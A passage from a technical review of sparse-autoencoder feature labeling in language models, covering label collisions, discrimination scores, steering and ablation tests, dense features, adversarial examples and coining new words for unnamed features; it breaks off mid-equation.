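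A search for features that affect the choice between "is" and "are" will return many features related to number. The fifteen most common labels in the corpus cover 326 of the 722 features, and all fifteen concern number or gender. A random sample of features would probably show much less overlap. McCann accepts that the exact figures are specific to this corpus. The labels supply 80.9% of the possible bits for Pythia but only 61.8% for Gemma, which McCann attributes mainly to Gemma having more features from the same conceptual area. The two networks' 470 and 277 entries, minus the one duplicate McCann mentions, add up to 746 rather than the reported 722.

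The high overlap still matters because researchers often select features for a task, which puts them in a crowded part of the dictionary like this. If they write that the network uses its plural-noun feature to choose a verb, a reader can't tell which feature they mean.

The labelers' task probably influenced their wording too. Marks and colleagues separately asked a group of machine learning researchers to describe features, and noticed that the researchers often wrote descriptions like "text about politics" but missed grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns". The experts who labeled the corpus were studying agreement, so they had reason to look for grammar. With a different task, they might have labeled the algebra feature "algebra".

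McCann expects different features to share a label even more often when language models write the labels, because these models favor short, generic phrases. The evidence for this is mixed. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt looked through machine-written labels for SAE features in all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. More than 150 labels mentioned coffee, but only three were exactly the same. Such labels can evidently be long enough to make exact duplicates rare.

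Two labels can be worded differently without reflecting a difference between their features. Five features in layer 18 had labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". For each label, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that should activate its feature especially strongly, such as "WiFi" for the café feature. If the labels distinguished the features, each feature should have responded more strongly than the other four to its own list. Only two of the five did. The test was small, and most of the terms had little or no surrounding text, which puts features that depend on context at a disadvantage. Still, counting identical labels would have missed this overlap.

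### Testing a label against its neighbors

A detection score can't reveal collision when two features have the same label and are active on the same test texts, because both then get the same score. McCann presents this as a formal result, though it follows almost immediately from how the score works. In practice, features with the same label usually differ on some texts, and the proposed remedy is to test the label on exactly those texts. McCann calls the result a discrimination score. The procedure for a feature $f$ with label $E(f)$ is as follows:

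1. Record which texts in a reference collection activate each feature.
2. Find the $k$ features most similar to $f$. Similarity here is the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one.
3. For each of these neighbors $g$, draw pairs of texts: $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$.
4. Give a language model the label, without saying which text is which, and ask how likely each text is to activate the feature. Call its answer $J$.
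5. Compute how often it rates the right text higher, averaged over the set of neighbors $D(f)$:

$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g \in D(f)} \Pr\left[\, J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f)) \,\right].$$

Suppose $f$ is active on plural nouns in algebra. One of its four neighbors is active on singular nouns in algebra, and the other three are active on plural nouns in recipes, news and contracts, respectively. The label "plural nouns" separates $f$ from the singular-noun feature, but not from the other three. If the language model breaks ties at random, the label's expected score is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.625$. The label "algebra" separates $f$ from every neighbor except the singular-noun feature and scores 0.875, and "plural nouns in algebra" separates it from all four and scores 1.

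Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi's tests with similar inactive texts also penalize labels that are too broad. The discrimination score adds a principled way to choose those texts. The other features in the dictionary determine which comparisons to make, so the choice depends on how the network's activations vary rather than on what people consider similar. For the label "food", for example, researchers don't have to guess whether soup or fireworks would make a good test.

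McCann proposed the score but didn't test it, so how well it works is unknown. With eight neighbors and four pairs for each, a feature needs 32 comparisons, which would take a lot of compute for a dictionary of millions of features. The score is undefined for two features that are always active together. If two features overlap almost completely, the few texts that separate them may do so only because of where the activity threshold lies. A score near 0.5 has at least two possible explanations. The features may differ in a way that the explainer couldn't put into words, or the SAE may have divided one region of activation space arbitrarily, as the seed experiments suggest it sometimes does. Checking whether both features recur with other seeds would help to decide between these explanations.

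McCann also suggests a correction that is easier to compute: divide a label's detection score by the number of features that carry the label. A detection score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would drop to 0.0094. However, an explainer could avoid the penalty by adding a different meaningless word to each label. The correction also lowers the scores of true labels when a network has several features for the same thing.

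### Swapping a neuron's value to test its label

Even a label that fits only one feature may not describe the feature's effects. Researchers base most labels on inputs, and information in an activation may not affect what the network does next. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene by changing the feature inside the network and observing the output.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran an early systematic test of this kind on the labels that Bills and colleagues had produced with GPT-4 for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They first checked whether the labels matched the inputs that activated the neurons, using 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. On average, only 64% of the words and phrases that fit a label activated the neuron, and the label covered only 50% of the strings that did.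 For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

For the interventions, the researchers used tasks that depend on a labeled concept. For example, given "The year after 2023 is", the network should answer 2024. They ran the network on "The year after 2000 is", recorded the tested neurons' values, and inserted those values while it processed the 2023 prompt. If the neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. If the answer stays at 2024, the neurons don't carry the year in a form that this task uses.

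Huang and colleagues tested groups of neurons with related labels, covering numbers, verbs, times and places. In most tasks, the neurons with the best-scoring labels for a concept affected the answers about as much as randomly chosen neurons did. Neurons chosen by number labels had a somewhat larger effect. In every task, neurons chosen by how closely their activity tracked the relevant tokens had a much larger effect than those chosen by label.

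The test used neurons rather than SAE features, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer. The labels may therefore have failed partly because they described neurons. But the third method succeeded with the same neurons, so the activity records contained useful information that was missing from the labels. One reason may be that the labels are vague. More than 30% of Bills and colleagues' labels contain the words "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might work better for labels. It would remove some of the ambiguity, though somebody would still have to define the terms.

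### Steering coffee, coffins and tennis

Ronge and colleagues tested SAE features by steering Llama, amplifying or suppressing one feature at a time with a coefficient that set the strength of the change. The effect often matched the feature's label. With the layer 18 feature for "mentions of coffee and related terms" at a coefficient of 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Steering with a feature for expressions of regret turned happy stories sad.

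The feature in the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* is labeled "references to coffee", but it responds to the token "coff", which also begins "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the feature and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". This is evidence against the label and for one that describes spelling. Similarly, suppressing a feature labeled as exposure to "hazards or influential experiences" removed the word "exposure" from a text about photography.

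The three features labeled "references to coffee" are in layers 6, 19 and 29, and steering them had different effects. A researcher who wanted to make the model talk about coffee couldn't have chosen among them by label. Even with a good feature, the right steering strength is hard to predict. Amplifying a tennis feature with a coefficient of 1 changed the model's favorite sport from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at a coefficient of 2.

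Ronge and colleagues present these as selected cases, so the examples don't show how common the failures are. They do show that a label can be wrong about a feature's effects without any sign of it in the wording.

### Association and effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) looked at the problem more generally in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Researchers often pick features for a task by a discovery score, such as the correlation between a feature's activity and the network's answer. They then amplify or remove these features and expect the answer to change accordingly.

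A simplified case shows why it might not. Suppose two neurons have the same value on every text, and the network's output depends only on the second. The first neuron's activity then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. Ordinary text can't reveal this, because the two neurons' values always match there. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the activation in a direction in which the observed data don't vary, networks that behave identically on all those data can respond to it in opposite ways. Their theorem isn't about labels, but a label written only from activating texts rests on the same kind of evidence, so even a perfect fit to those texts doesn't guarantee anything about the feature's effects.

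In a real network, researchers can do better without running every intervention, because they can compute gradients. Removing a feature with strength $z$ and direction $d$ should change the output $F$ by approximately

$$\Delta F \approx -z\,(d \cdot \nabla F),$$

added up over the tokens where the feature is active. TCAV also relies on the product of a direction and a gradient.

Guo and colleagues compared these predictions with the effects of actually removing features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. When removing a feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of that effect in 91–97% of cases. A linear probe, which predicts the output from the feature's activity on the last token, was right in only 17–35%. It scored below chance mostly because many features were inactive on the last token. In those cases the probe predicted no change, which the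 researchers counted as wrong.

In one example, Gemma gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a discovery score ranked first barely changed that probability, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results. In the wider comparison, which is more representative, sets of features chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, for every model and task.

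Huang and colleagues did succeed in choosing neurons by their activity, but they changed hundreds at once and only needed to find roughly where a concept was stored. Predicting the size and direction of a single feature's effect is harder. The gradient has limits too, because it describes the effect of small changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their maximum observed activity, predictions from the gradient were mostly far off, so strong steering still needs a direct test.

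### Labels written from the output

If labels based on inputs say too little about effects, an explainer can write labels from the effects instead. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways to do this. The simpler one takes the feature's direction $v$ and applies the final step of the language model, which turns an activation into a score for every token:

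$$w = W_U \,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v).$$

LayerNorm is a rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that holds one direction per token. The explainer reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a label. The other method amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 random text snippets, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most. Both methods take much less compute than searching a large collection for texts that activate the feature.

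Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the feature was more active, on average, on the first five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model under study continued phrases such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. Another language model then had to pick, using the label, which of the three sets of texts belonged to the feature, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

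Input-based labels usually did better on the input test and output-based labels on the output test, sometimes by 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that combined both kinds of information generally did best on both. For example, one feature is active in texts about business and competition, and it makes the model more likely to write about war. A reader would need both facts to guess that it promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Even the best labels passed the output test only about 66% of the time for SAEs trained on the model's main stream of activations, and 45–50% for SAEs trained on the output of one component within a layer.

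The researchers also compared input-based and output-based labels for 100 features by hand, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output-based label was a broader version of the input-based one, and for another 23, the labels described different aspects of the feature that made sense together. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. An input-based label is therefore often a fair guide to a feature's effect on the output, but that effect still needs to be checked.

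Output-based labels can also help with features that seem never to be active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for 1,850 such features, based on the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the main stream and 9% of the others. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start marker and a single token, so some of these features may rarely matter in ordinary text.

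All of this still depends on vocabulary. The explainer starts from a list of the model's tokens, most of which are words or pieces of words, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect difficulties with features that words don't express naturally, such as those for a token's position in the text. Several features can also share an output-based label. In McCann's corpus, 18 features have the label "promotes plural verbs", 14 "predicts plural verbs" and 9 "promotes plural verb forms". McCann counts these as three labels, although they seem to describe the same effect.

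### Features that direct attention

Many features don't promote any recognizable group of tokens. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for those that do, using only the weights of the SAE and the language model. They required a feature's ten most promoted tokens to be similar in spelling and in the model's own representation, and its effect to be concentrated on few tokens. About 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed. These percentages depend on the thresholds, which are partly arbitrary because the researchers set each one at the median of a chosen layer. The features that passed did have the predicted effect. In 88–100% of pairs, removing a feature that had passed changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature that had failed.

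In Llama 3.1 8B, hardly any features in the early layers promote a coherent group of tokens, while more than half do in the last layer. Many early features instead respond to a coherent group of input tokens, so an explainer that relied on outputs alone would do badly in the early layers of this model.

Other features act on attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a language model draws information from. Such a feature can change which earlier tokens a given token attends to, or make a token more likely to receive attention from later ones. Liu and Deng identified candidate features from the weights and removed them one at a time. Removing a feature of the first kind typically changed attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable feature. For the second kind, the effect was typically 9 to 37 times as large.

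Marks and colleagues describe a case that may be similar. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". Pythia has features that detect the start of a clause like "that the managers like" and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. A reader who saw only the activating texts might label such a feature "the word 'that'", which would be roughly right about the inputs but would leave out the feature's role in subject-verb agreement.

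People can describe these roles in a sentence, but few everyday words name them, and they can't be read off a list of promoted tokens. An explainer that has to produce a short noun phrase will tend to name the topic of the text instead, partly because that format leaves no room to say what the feature does.

### When a coarse label is enough

Many uses of a label don't require it to identify one feature or predict its effects. For example, a researcher can search for "coffee", get 150 features, and inspect them. Ronge and colleagues found that every feature with "coffee" in its label was active on at least one coffee-related token, so this search would at least return relevant candidates. Despite their criticism, Huang and colleagues accept that labels are useful for exploring, and Guo and colleagues accept the same of discovery scores.

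Marks and colleagues provide the best evidence that rough descriptions can be enough. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On balanced test data, its predictions matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession 61.9% of the time. They found 67 features that contributed to its decisions, inspected each by hand, and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession, such as features for language associated with women. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and accuracy on gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance.

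Several of the removed features might have had the same label, but this didn't matter because the researchers needed to remove all of them. They only had to decide whether each feature was relevant to the job. They selected the 67 features by their estimated effect on the classifier, looked at both the texts that activated each feature and the output tokens it affected, and measured the result. If they had only searched a list of labels for "gender", they might have missed features with other names or removed features that the classifier didn't use.

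A coarse label is therefore enough for listing candidates, getting a rough overview of the topics in a dictionary, or removing a whole theme if someone measures the outcome. Choosing one feature to steer also requires trying it at several strengths. A claim that the network uses a particular feature for a particular purpose needs the feature's number and layer as well as an intervention. Counting labels is a poor way to count concepts, because 101 features labeled "plural nouns" could represent one concept or dozens.

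The least safe use of labels is to conclude that a network has no feature for something because a search found nothing. The feature may be listed under a broader or different word, or it may have no label, in which case no search term will find it.

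## Deciding whether an unnamed feature is noise or structure

After labeling, some features still have no label, or have one that failed its test. Some of these are probably noise, reflecting accidents of the discovery method and nothing in the network. Others may be structure that the readers or language models didn't recognize. Deleting all of these features removes any such structure along with the noise, so the final account of the network will contain only what somebody could name.

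### How much is left over

In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers sorted the 16,384 features of an SAE for a late layer of Gemma 2 9B into five categories. For each feature, they could read 20 excerpts that activate it, labels from three language models, and scores for each label. The table shows how many features ended up in each category, with the number that an expert judged by hand in parentheses.

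| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| Noisy: no coherent pattern in the excerpts | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |
| Labels missed a pattern in spelling or word form | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Labels missed a topic, tone or other context | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |

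By these totals, 45% to 51% of the features are well explained and 43% to 46% are noisy. The experts seem to agree closely, but each judged only 85 to 106 features by hand. A classifier trained on those judgments labeled the rest, and so produced most of the 7,000 or so "noisy" verdicts. Among the features the experts judged by hand, only 18% to 24% were noisy. That doesn't show that the true share is lower, because the system chose typical and ambiguous features for them to inspect, not a random sample.

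The classifier was not very good. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' and the classifier's judgments with a reference set of 233 features, which one of the researchers had labeled with help from the language model Claude Opus 4.8. Averaged over the five categories, the experts' F1 scores were 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's were 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contains many hard cases, so the classifier probably does better on ordinary features. The labels also reflect one person's understanding of the categories.

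Kim and colleagues argue that the labels are still good enough to identify the main type of failure, since all three experts arrived at the same one. The three results may share a source of error, in which case I would give this agreement less weight.

All three classifiers used the same eleven numbers per feature, which summarize its label scores, how far the three language models agreed, and how its activity is distributed. They did not use the excerpts. If the language models describe a feature badly and in different ways, its numbers will resemble those of a noisy feature, even if it has structure the models could not describe. Features with low label scores also went straight to the failure categories. Kim and colleagues had set the default cutoff for these scores partly to keep the two groups roughly balanced, which may explain some of the near-even split.

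Without the experts, a rule based only on label scores classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained and only 10% as noisy. Using the experts' results, including the classifier's verdicts, correctly identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features. Label scores are therefore a poor way to detect noise, which is consistent with the good scores that partly random dictionaries received.

The experts could also go wrong, depending on what they read first. Two looked for a pattern in the excerpts before reading the labels. The third started with a summary of the labels, which for one feature was the word "missing". The expert searched the excerpts for that idea, found few matches and rejected the label. A closer look showed that the excerpts expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and the expert reversed the verdict. The same thing happened with two more features. The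 labels were right in all three cases, and reading the summary first seems to have narrowed what the expert accepted as a match. Three reversals by one person are thin evidence, but Kim and colleagues sensibly recommend showing the excerpts first.

"Noisy" here describes what a reader finds in 20 excerpts. A feature could have a precise function in the network that those excerpts don't show. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features defined by their effect on the output may need their own category.

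### Features that are active almost everywhere

Most SAE features are active on very few tokens, but many SAEs also contain dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. Almost any text can activate a dense feature, so the excerpts that activate it usually have nothing obvious in common. In *Interpretable dense features*, Chen and Batson (2025) write that they had often assumed such features were noise.

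Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this assumption by retraining. They trained an SAE on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B and found the region of activation space that its dense features span. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that cover this region, then

$$x' = x - U U^{\mathsf T} x$$

is the activation with everything in the region removed. They then trained a new SAE on these reduced activations. If SAE training produced dense features regardless of the data, the new SAE should have had about as many as the old one. It had almost none. As a control, they removed the region spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, and the SAE they trained after that still had plenty of dense ones. Longer training didn't make dense features go away either.

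The test is good evidence that dense features depend on something in the activations. It doesn't show that the network uses it, or that each dense feature has its own meaning. The control is also imperfect because it matched the number of features but not the amount of variation removed, and the dense region may well contain more variation.

Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared both the encoder directions $e$ and the decoder directions $d$ of every two features:

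$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i} \; \cos(e_i, e_j)\cos(d_i, d_j).$$

For exact opposites, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Most features that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, probably because feature strengths can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. An explainer that labels the two separately gets examples from only half of the scale for each label.

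The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that dense features cover the same region across random seeds, even though the individual features do not recur. Anyone who tested the features one at a time for stability would have rejected many of them.

### What the dense features track

Sun and colleagues then looked for quantities that the dense features might follow, using public SAEs for all layers of Gemma 2 2B. One group followed the token's position in the text. To find these features, they measured how far each activation pointed along a feature's direction and compared this with the token's distance from the last period, the last line break and the start of the text. They counted a feature as a position feature if its rank correlation with any of these distances was above 0.4 or below -0.4. One such feature marks the beginnings of paragraphs. It did not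 respond to line breaks that the researchers inserted only for formatting, so it seems to follow real paragraph boundaries. An explainer looking for a shared topic would not find one, because a paragraph can be about anything.

A second group is harder to interpret from text. In the late layer, about 40% of the dense features read largely from activation directions that barely affect the model's next-token scores. The excerpts that activate these features show no clear pattern, and the tokens the features promote are mostly odd ones that were rare in training, so neither the inputs nor the outputs, the usual sources for a label, suggest one.

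These features can still affect the model's confidence, because the network rescales the whole activation before it computes the scores. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 that favors one token over another and a component of 4 that affects neither. Its length is 5, so dividing by the length reduces the first component to $3/5 = 0.6$. Without the second component, the length would be 3 and the first component would become 1. If these rescaled values are the gap between the two tokens' scores, the second component lowers the favored token's probability from 73% to 65% but doesn't change which token is favored.

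Sun and colleagues found evidence of this mechanism by removing the information along individual directions and measuring the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Removing some of these features changed the entropy much more than removing randomly chosen features. For the pair with the strongest effect, removal lowered the entropy, as in the example. When they held the rescaling factor fixed, most of the effect disappeared. Other features in the group had almost no effect on entropy, and what they do is unknown.

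A third group of features, mainly in the middle layers, stays active over long stretches of text and seems to track the current topic. In one article, one feature of a pair was active on facts about a casino and its opposite on the search for a buyer. In another article, the same two features separated healthcare from a press conference. When a language model described the first feature from five excerpts of a single text, it wrote specific descriptions like "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music". When the five excerpts came from different texts, it wrote vague ones like "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

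To test whether these features affect the output, Sun and colleagues steered Gemma toward one feature of a pair or the other while it continued a text. A language model then judged which feature's excerpts the continuation resembled more, or answered "unclear". For the eleven most successful pairs, it answered "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when the excerpts came from the text being continued, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Part of this gap is expected, because a continuation is likely to resemble excerpts from its own text. Steering also often switched the judgment to the intended feature, which is better evidence that the features affect the output.

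Sun and colleagues suggest that these features work like registers, which store whichever topic is current. If so, no topic label can be correct across texts, just as no single noun gives the meaning of "it". They can't rule out that the features instead represent a general property that is hard to describe.

The remaining groups include features in the last layers that promote tokens beginning with a particular letter. Others, in early layers, respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. No single part of speech predicted their activity well, so the researchers combined several into a category they called "meaningful words". One pair of features mostly follows the direction in which the activations vary most.

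### Whether only the describable features were rescued

Together, these categories cover less than half of the dense features. Similarly, when Chen and Batson examined the ten densest features in a dictionary of 30 million, they found plausible interpretations for only six, such as commas and possible ends of sentences.

The successes show that whether a feature can be named can depend on the evidence and vocabulary available. Nobody could name the entropy features from excerpts or lists of promoted tokens, but researchers could describe some of them in a sentence once they had a measurement of the model's uncertainty and a term from statistics. An annotator with 20 excerpts and instructions to look for meaning would reasonably have labeled many of these features noisy.

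A less encouraging reading of the same results is that human-vocabulary bias has moved from everyday words to technical ones. Sun and colleagues tested the features against quantities that engineers and linguists had already named, so the features they identified as structure are the ones that matched one of those quantities. These quantities suit a network better than a list of topics does, but a feature that tracks a quantity nobody has defined would still fail every test.

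I find this objection

 mostly right about the descriptions, but it doesn't apply to the retraining test. That test used only how often features are active, so it gave evidence of structure in the dense region before anyone had described a single feature. It covers the unexplained features too, though only as a group. Some of them could still be noise. Sun and colleagues suspect that certain dense features are jumbles of several rarer ones, and that others describe real structure along badly chosen directions.

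A feature with no clear meaning alone could still contribute to a combination of features that has one. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines the whole set of features that are active on a text. Texts with similar sets tend to have similar meanings, but the sets match human categories no better than the raw activations do. Adding an adjective to a noun can also switch off many features that the noun had activated.

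### Training the dense features away

Whether dense features are noise also matters for how researchers build SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025 to discourage them with an extra penalty. The usual penalty for their type of SAE counts active features, so it depends only on the average frequency. Theirs adds a term that grows with the square of each feature's frequency. If feature $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens, the penalty is proportional to

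$$\sum_i \left( p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0} \right),$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the second term starts to dominate. With $p_0 = 0.1$, one feature that is active on 40% of tokens costs $0.4 + 1.6 = 2$. Four features that are each active on 10% cost only $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$, although the usual penalty would treat the two cases the same.

The new penalty removed most dense features and made reconstruction only slightly worse. To judge the effect on interpretability, Smith and colleagues weighted each feature's label score by how often the feature is active. Suppose 99 features score 0.9 and are each active on one token in 10,000, while one feature scores 0.2 and is active on half of all tokens. The plain average is 0.89, but the weighted average is 0.21, which better describes the features a reader would see active on an ordinary text. The new penalty tended to improve the weighted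 average.

Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was progress. The dense features might have been meaningful, and the penalty might only split each one into several rarer features just as hard to interpret, "sweeping the problem under the rug". A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of their report that describes the penalty, objected that the penalty could lead further away from the network's real features while the scores improve. One of the researchers replied that this was quite plausible and that they had shared the method as an idea for others to try.

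A sparse autoencoder might split one feature for position in the sentence into four, each covering part of the sentence. A label such as "the start of a clause" could then fit one of them fairly well, and nobody would notice that all four track position.

There are good reasons for some penalty on dense features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes an extreme case, an SAE for a Pythia model in which 10.18% of the features were active more than 90% of the time, and calls it pathological. But penalties are now part of widely available tools. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used one to train *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, and found that an aggressive version eliminates every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. A researcher using such an SAE has no dense features to discard by mistake, but also no way to learn what they track.

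### Image patterns that people can't see

Räz gives two reasons why something inside a network may match no human concept. The network may have failed to represent anything, or it may represent something that people can't access or understand. Adversarial examples are inputs, typically pictures, with changes too small for people to notice that make a network give a wrong answer. Räz mentions them as a possible case of a network failing to represent anything, but notes that they may also contain useful patterns.

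Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many errors on adversarial examples come from patterns in the data, which they call "features", that predict the right answer in ordinary pictures but are fragile and incomprehensible to people. In their main experiment, they took a picture of, say, a dog, changed it imperceptibly until a network classified it as a cat, and labeled it "cat". They did this for a whole dataset, so that nearly every picture looked mislabeled to a person, and then trained a new network on the result.

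Ilyas and colleagues report in a post about the work that the new network nevertheless classified 44% of ordinary, unaltered test pictures correctly. The dataset, CIFAR-10, has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. Only the invisible changes connected the altered pictures to their labels, so those changes must have contained information that a network can use to recognize real cats. This is strong evidence that a pattern people can't see isn't necessarily noise.

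Later work complicates this conclusion. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people who could recognize such patterns would use them to classify things or dismiss them as artifacts. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes patterns entangled with visible properties, which may be easier to interpret than they look, from patterns that are independent accidents of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the patterns are real features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular network.

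So a network's absurd mistake on a picture can have either cause, and looking harder at the picture doesn't show which. Ilyas and colleagues made progress by testing whether the pattern helped a second network classify new pictures, which didn't require anyone to see or name the pattern.

### A procedure for unnamed features

The same approach works for features that remain unnamed after labeling. Researchers should set the cutoffs for each step in advance and run some named features through the same steps for comparison.

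1. **Check for recurrence.** Train SAEs with other seeds and look for the feature, then for the region it lies in, since dense features may recur only as a region. A match can be partial. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), two features from different runs share the top tokens "mom", "dad" and "my". By the paper's measure, 98.75% of the first corresponds to the second, but only 54.76% of the second corresponds to the first. Recurrence alone doesn't prove that the network uses the feature, because the sparsity penalty can favor the same artificial combination every time.

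2. **Remove the region and retrain.** Take a group of similar unnamed features, remove the region they span from the activations, and train a new SAE. If just as many features of this kind appear again, the method probably produces them regardless of the data. If they disappear, they depended on something in the activations. For the control, remove a region that contains about as much variation. The group has to be small. The unstable features in GPT-2 together took up more than half of the layer, and removing all of that would leave too little to learn from.

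3. **Compare the feature with variables other than topic.** Useful candidates include position in the sentence or text, the entropy of the prediction, the first letter of the next token, and part of speech. Combine opposite features into a single scale first. With thousands of features and dozens of variables, some correlations will arise by chance, so confirm them on new texts. It also helps to write texts for the purpose, as one of the experts in Kim and colleagues' study wished to do. In *Life of an unsuccessful jailbreak*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) found that a feature which seemed to be about making bombs in one dataset also responded to usernames containing "bomb" and to the bomb emoji.

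4. **Intervene.** Remove the feature and compare the effect with that of removing random directions of similar strength. Measure changes in the whole prediction, its entropy and the network's attention, because a feature may not promote any particular word. The effect needn't be the same in every text. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found that few features have one consistent effect on the output. Features tied to context-dependent operations mostly had diffuse effects, so an inconsistent result is weak evidence of noise. If single features do too little to measure, remove a group and see how much the network's predictions get worse.

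5. **Discard only what fails every step.** A feature that recurs or has a measurable effect should stay in the analysis even if nothing in step 3 matches it. That step depends on which variables people have thought of, so failing it alone is no reason to discard anything. A rare feature may also fail all four tests for lack of data. If it was active on only 30 tokens, the right verdict is "undecided".

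## Coining new words or reporting features without names

Some features recur across seeds and affect the network's output but have no label. Researchers who want to keep such a feature in their account of the network can coin a word for it, or leave it unnamed and report its number, examples and effects.

### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, even where they seem to share one. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", which OpenAI researchers found in 2017 and whose activity tracks fairly well whether a text is positive or negative. Readers of that name will expect the neuron to respond to what they themselves call sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that what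 the neuron tracks probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has worked out. This is a mild remedy, since readers may soon ignore the subscript.

A useful word also needs the right level of abstraction. Nobody has a word for the exact position of the chairs around one particular table, because they would hardly ever use it. "Thing" applies to everything, so it conveys very little. "Doomscroll" and "vibe" lie in between, the first more precise and the second vaguer. Descriptions of networks can miss this middle level too. A full record of a network's arithmetic is exact but doesn't help people understand the network. Saying that the chess program AlphaZero will give up material for a better position is easy to understand but too general to help anyone control the program.

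Hewitt and colleagues give no formula for how specific a new word should be. They expect people to work this out by using the words and dropping those that are too narrow or too vague. This suggests that coining a word for each of an SAE's 16,384 features would be a mistake. Nobody could learn that many words, and a larger SAE would split many of the features anyway. New words make more sense for the few features that researchers refer to often.

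One objection to coining words is that people can already describe any concept with enough existing ones. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but reply that long descriptions are hard to reuse. Without the word "house", English would have no "houseboat" or "courthouse". So their argument is mostly about convenience, a weaker claim than their paper's title suggests. They also concede that naming a concept doesn't make it understandable. People would still have to learn it, as four top grandmasters did when researchers taught them chess concepts from AlphaZero.

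### Teaching a model one new word

Hewitt and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma, one of Google's language models. They added one token to the vocabulary, put it into ordinary requests, and adjusted only its embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. The rest of the model stayed fixed, so it behaves exactly as before on requests without the new word.

The training data consist of requests with two responses each, a chosen one that shows the intended meaning and a rejected one that doesn't. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, a follow-up from October 2025, measured the error with a two-part formula. Let $r_c$ be the logarithm of how many times likelier the chosen response is with the current embedding than in the original model, and $r_r$ the same for the rejected response. Training looks for the embedding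 $e_w$ that solves

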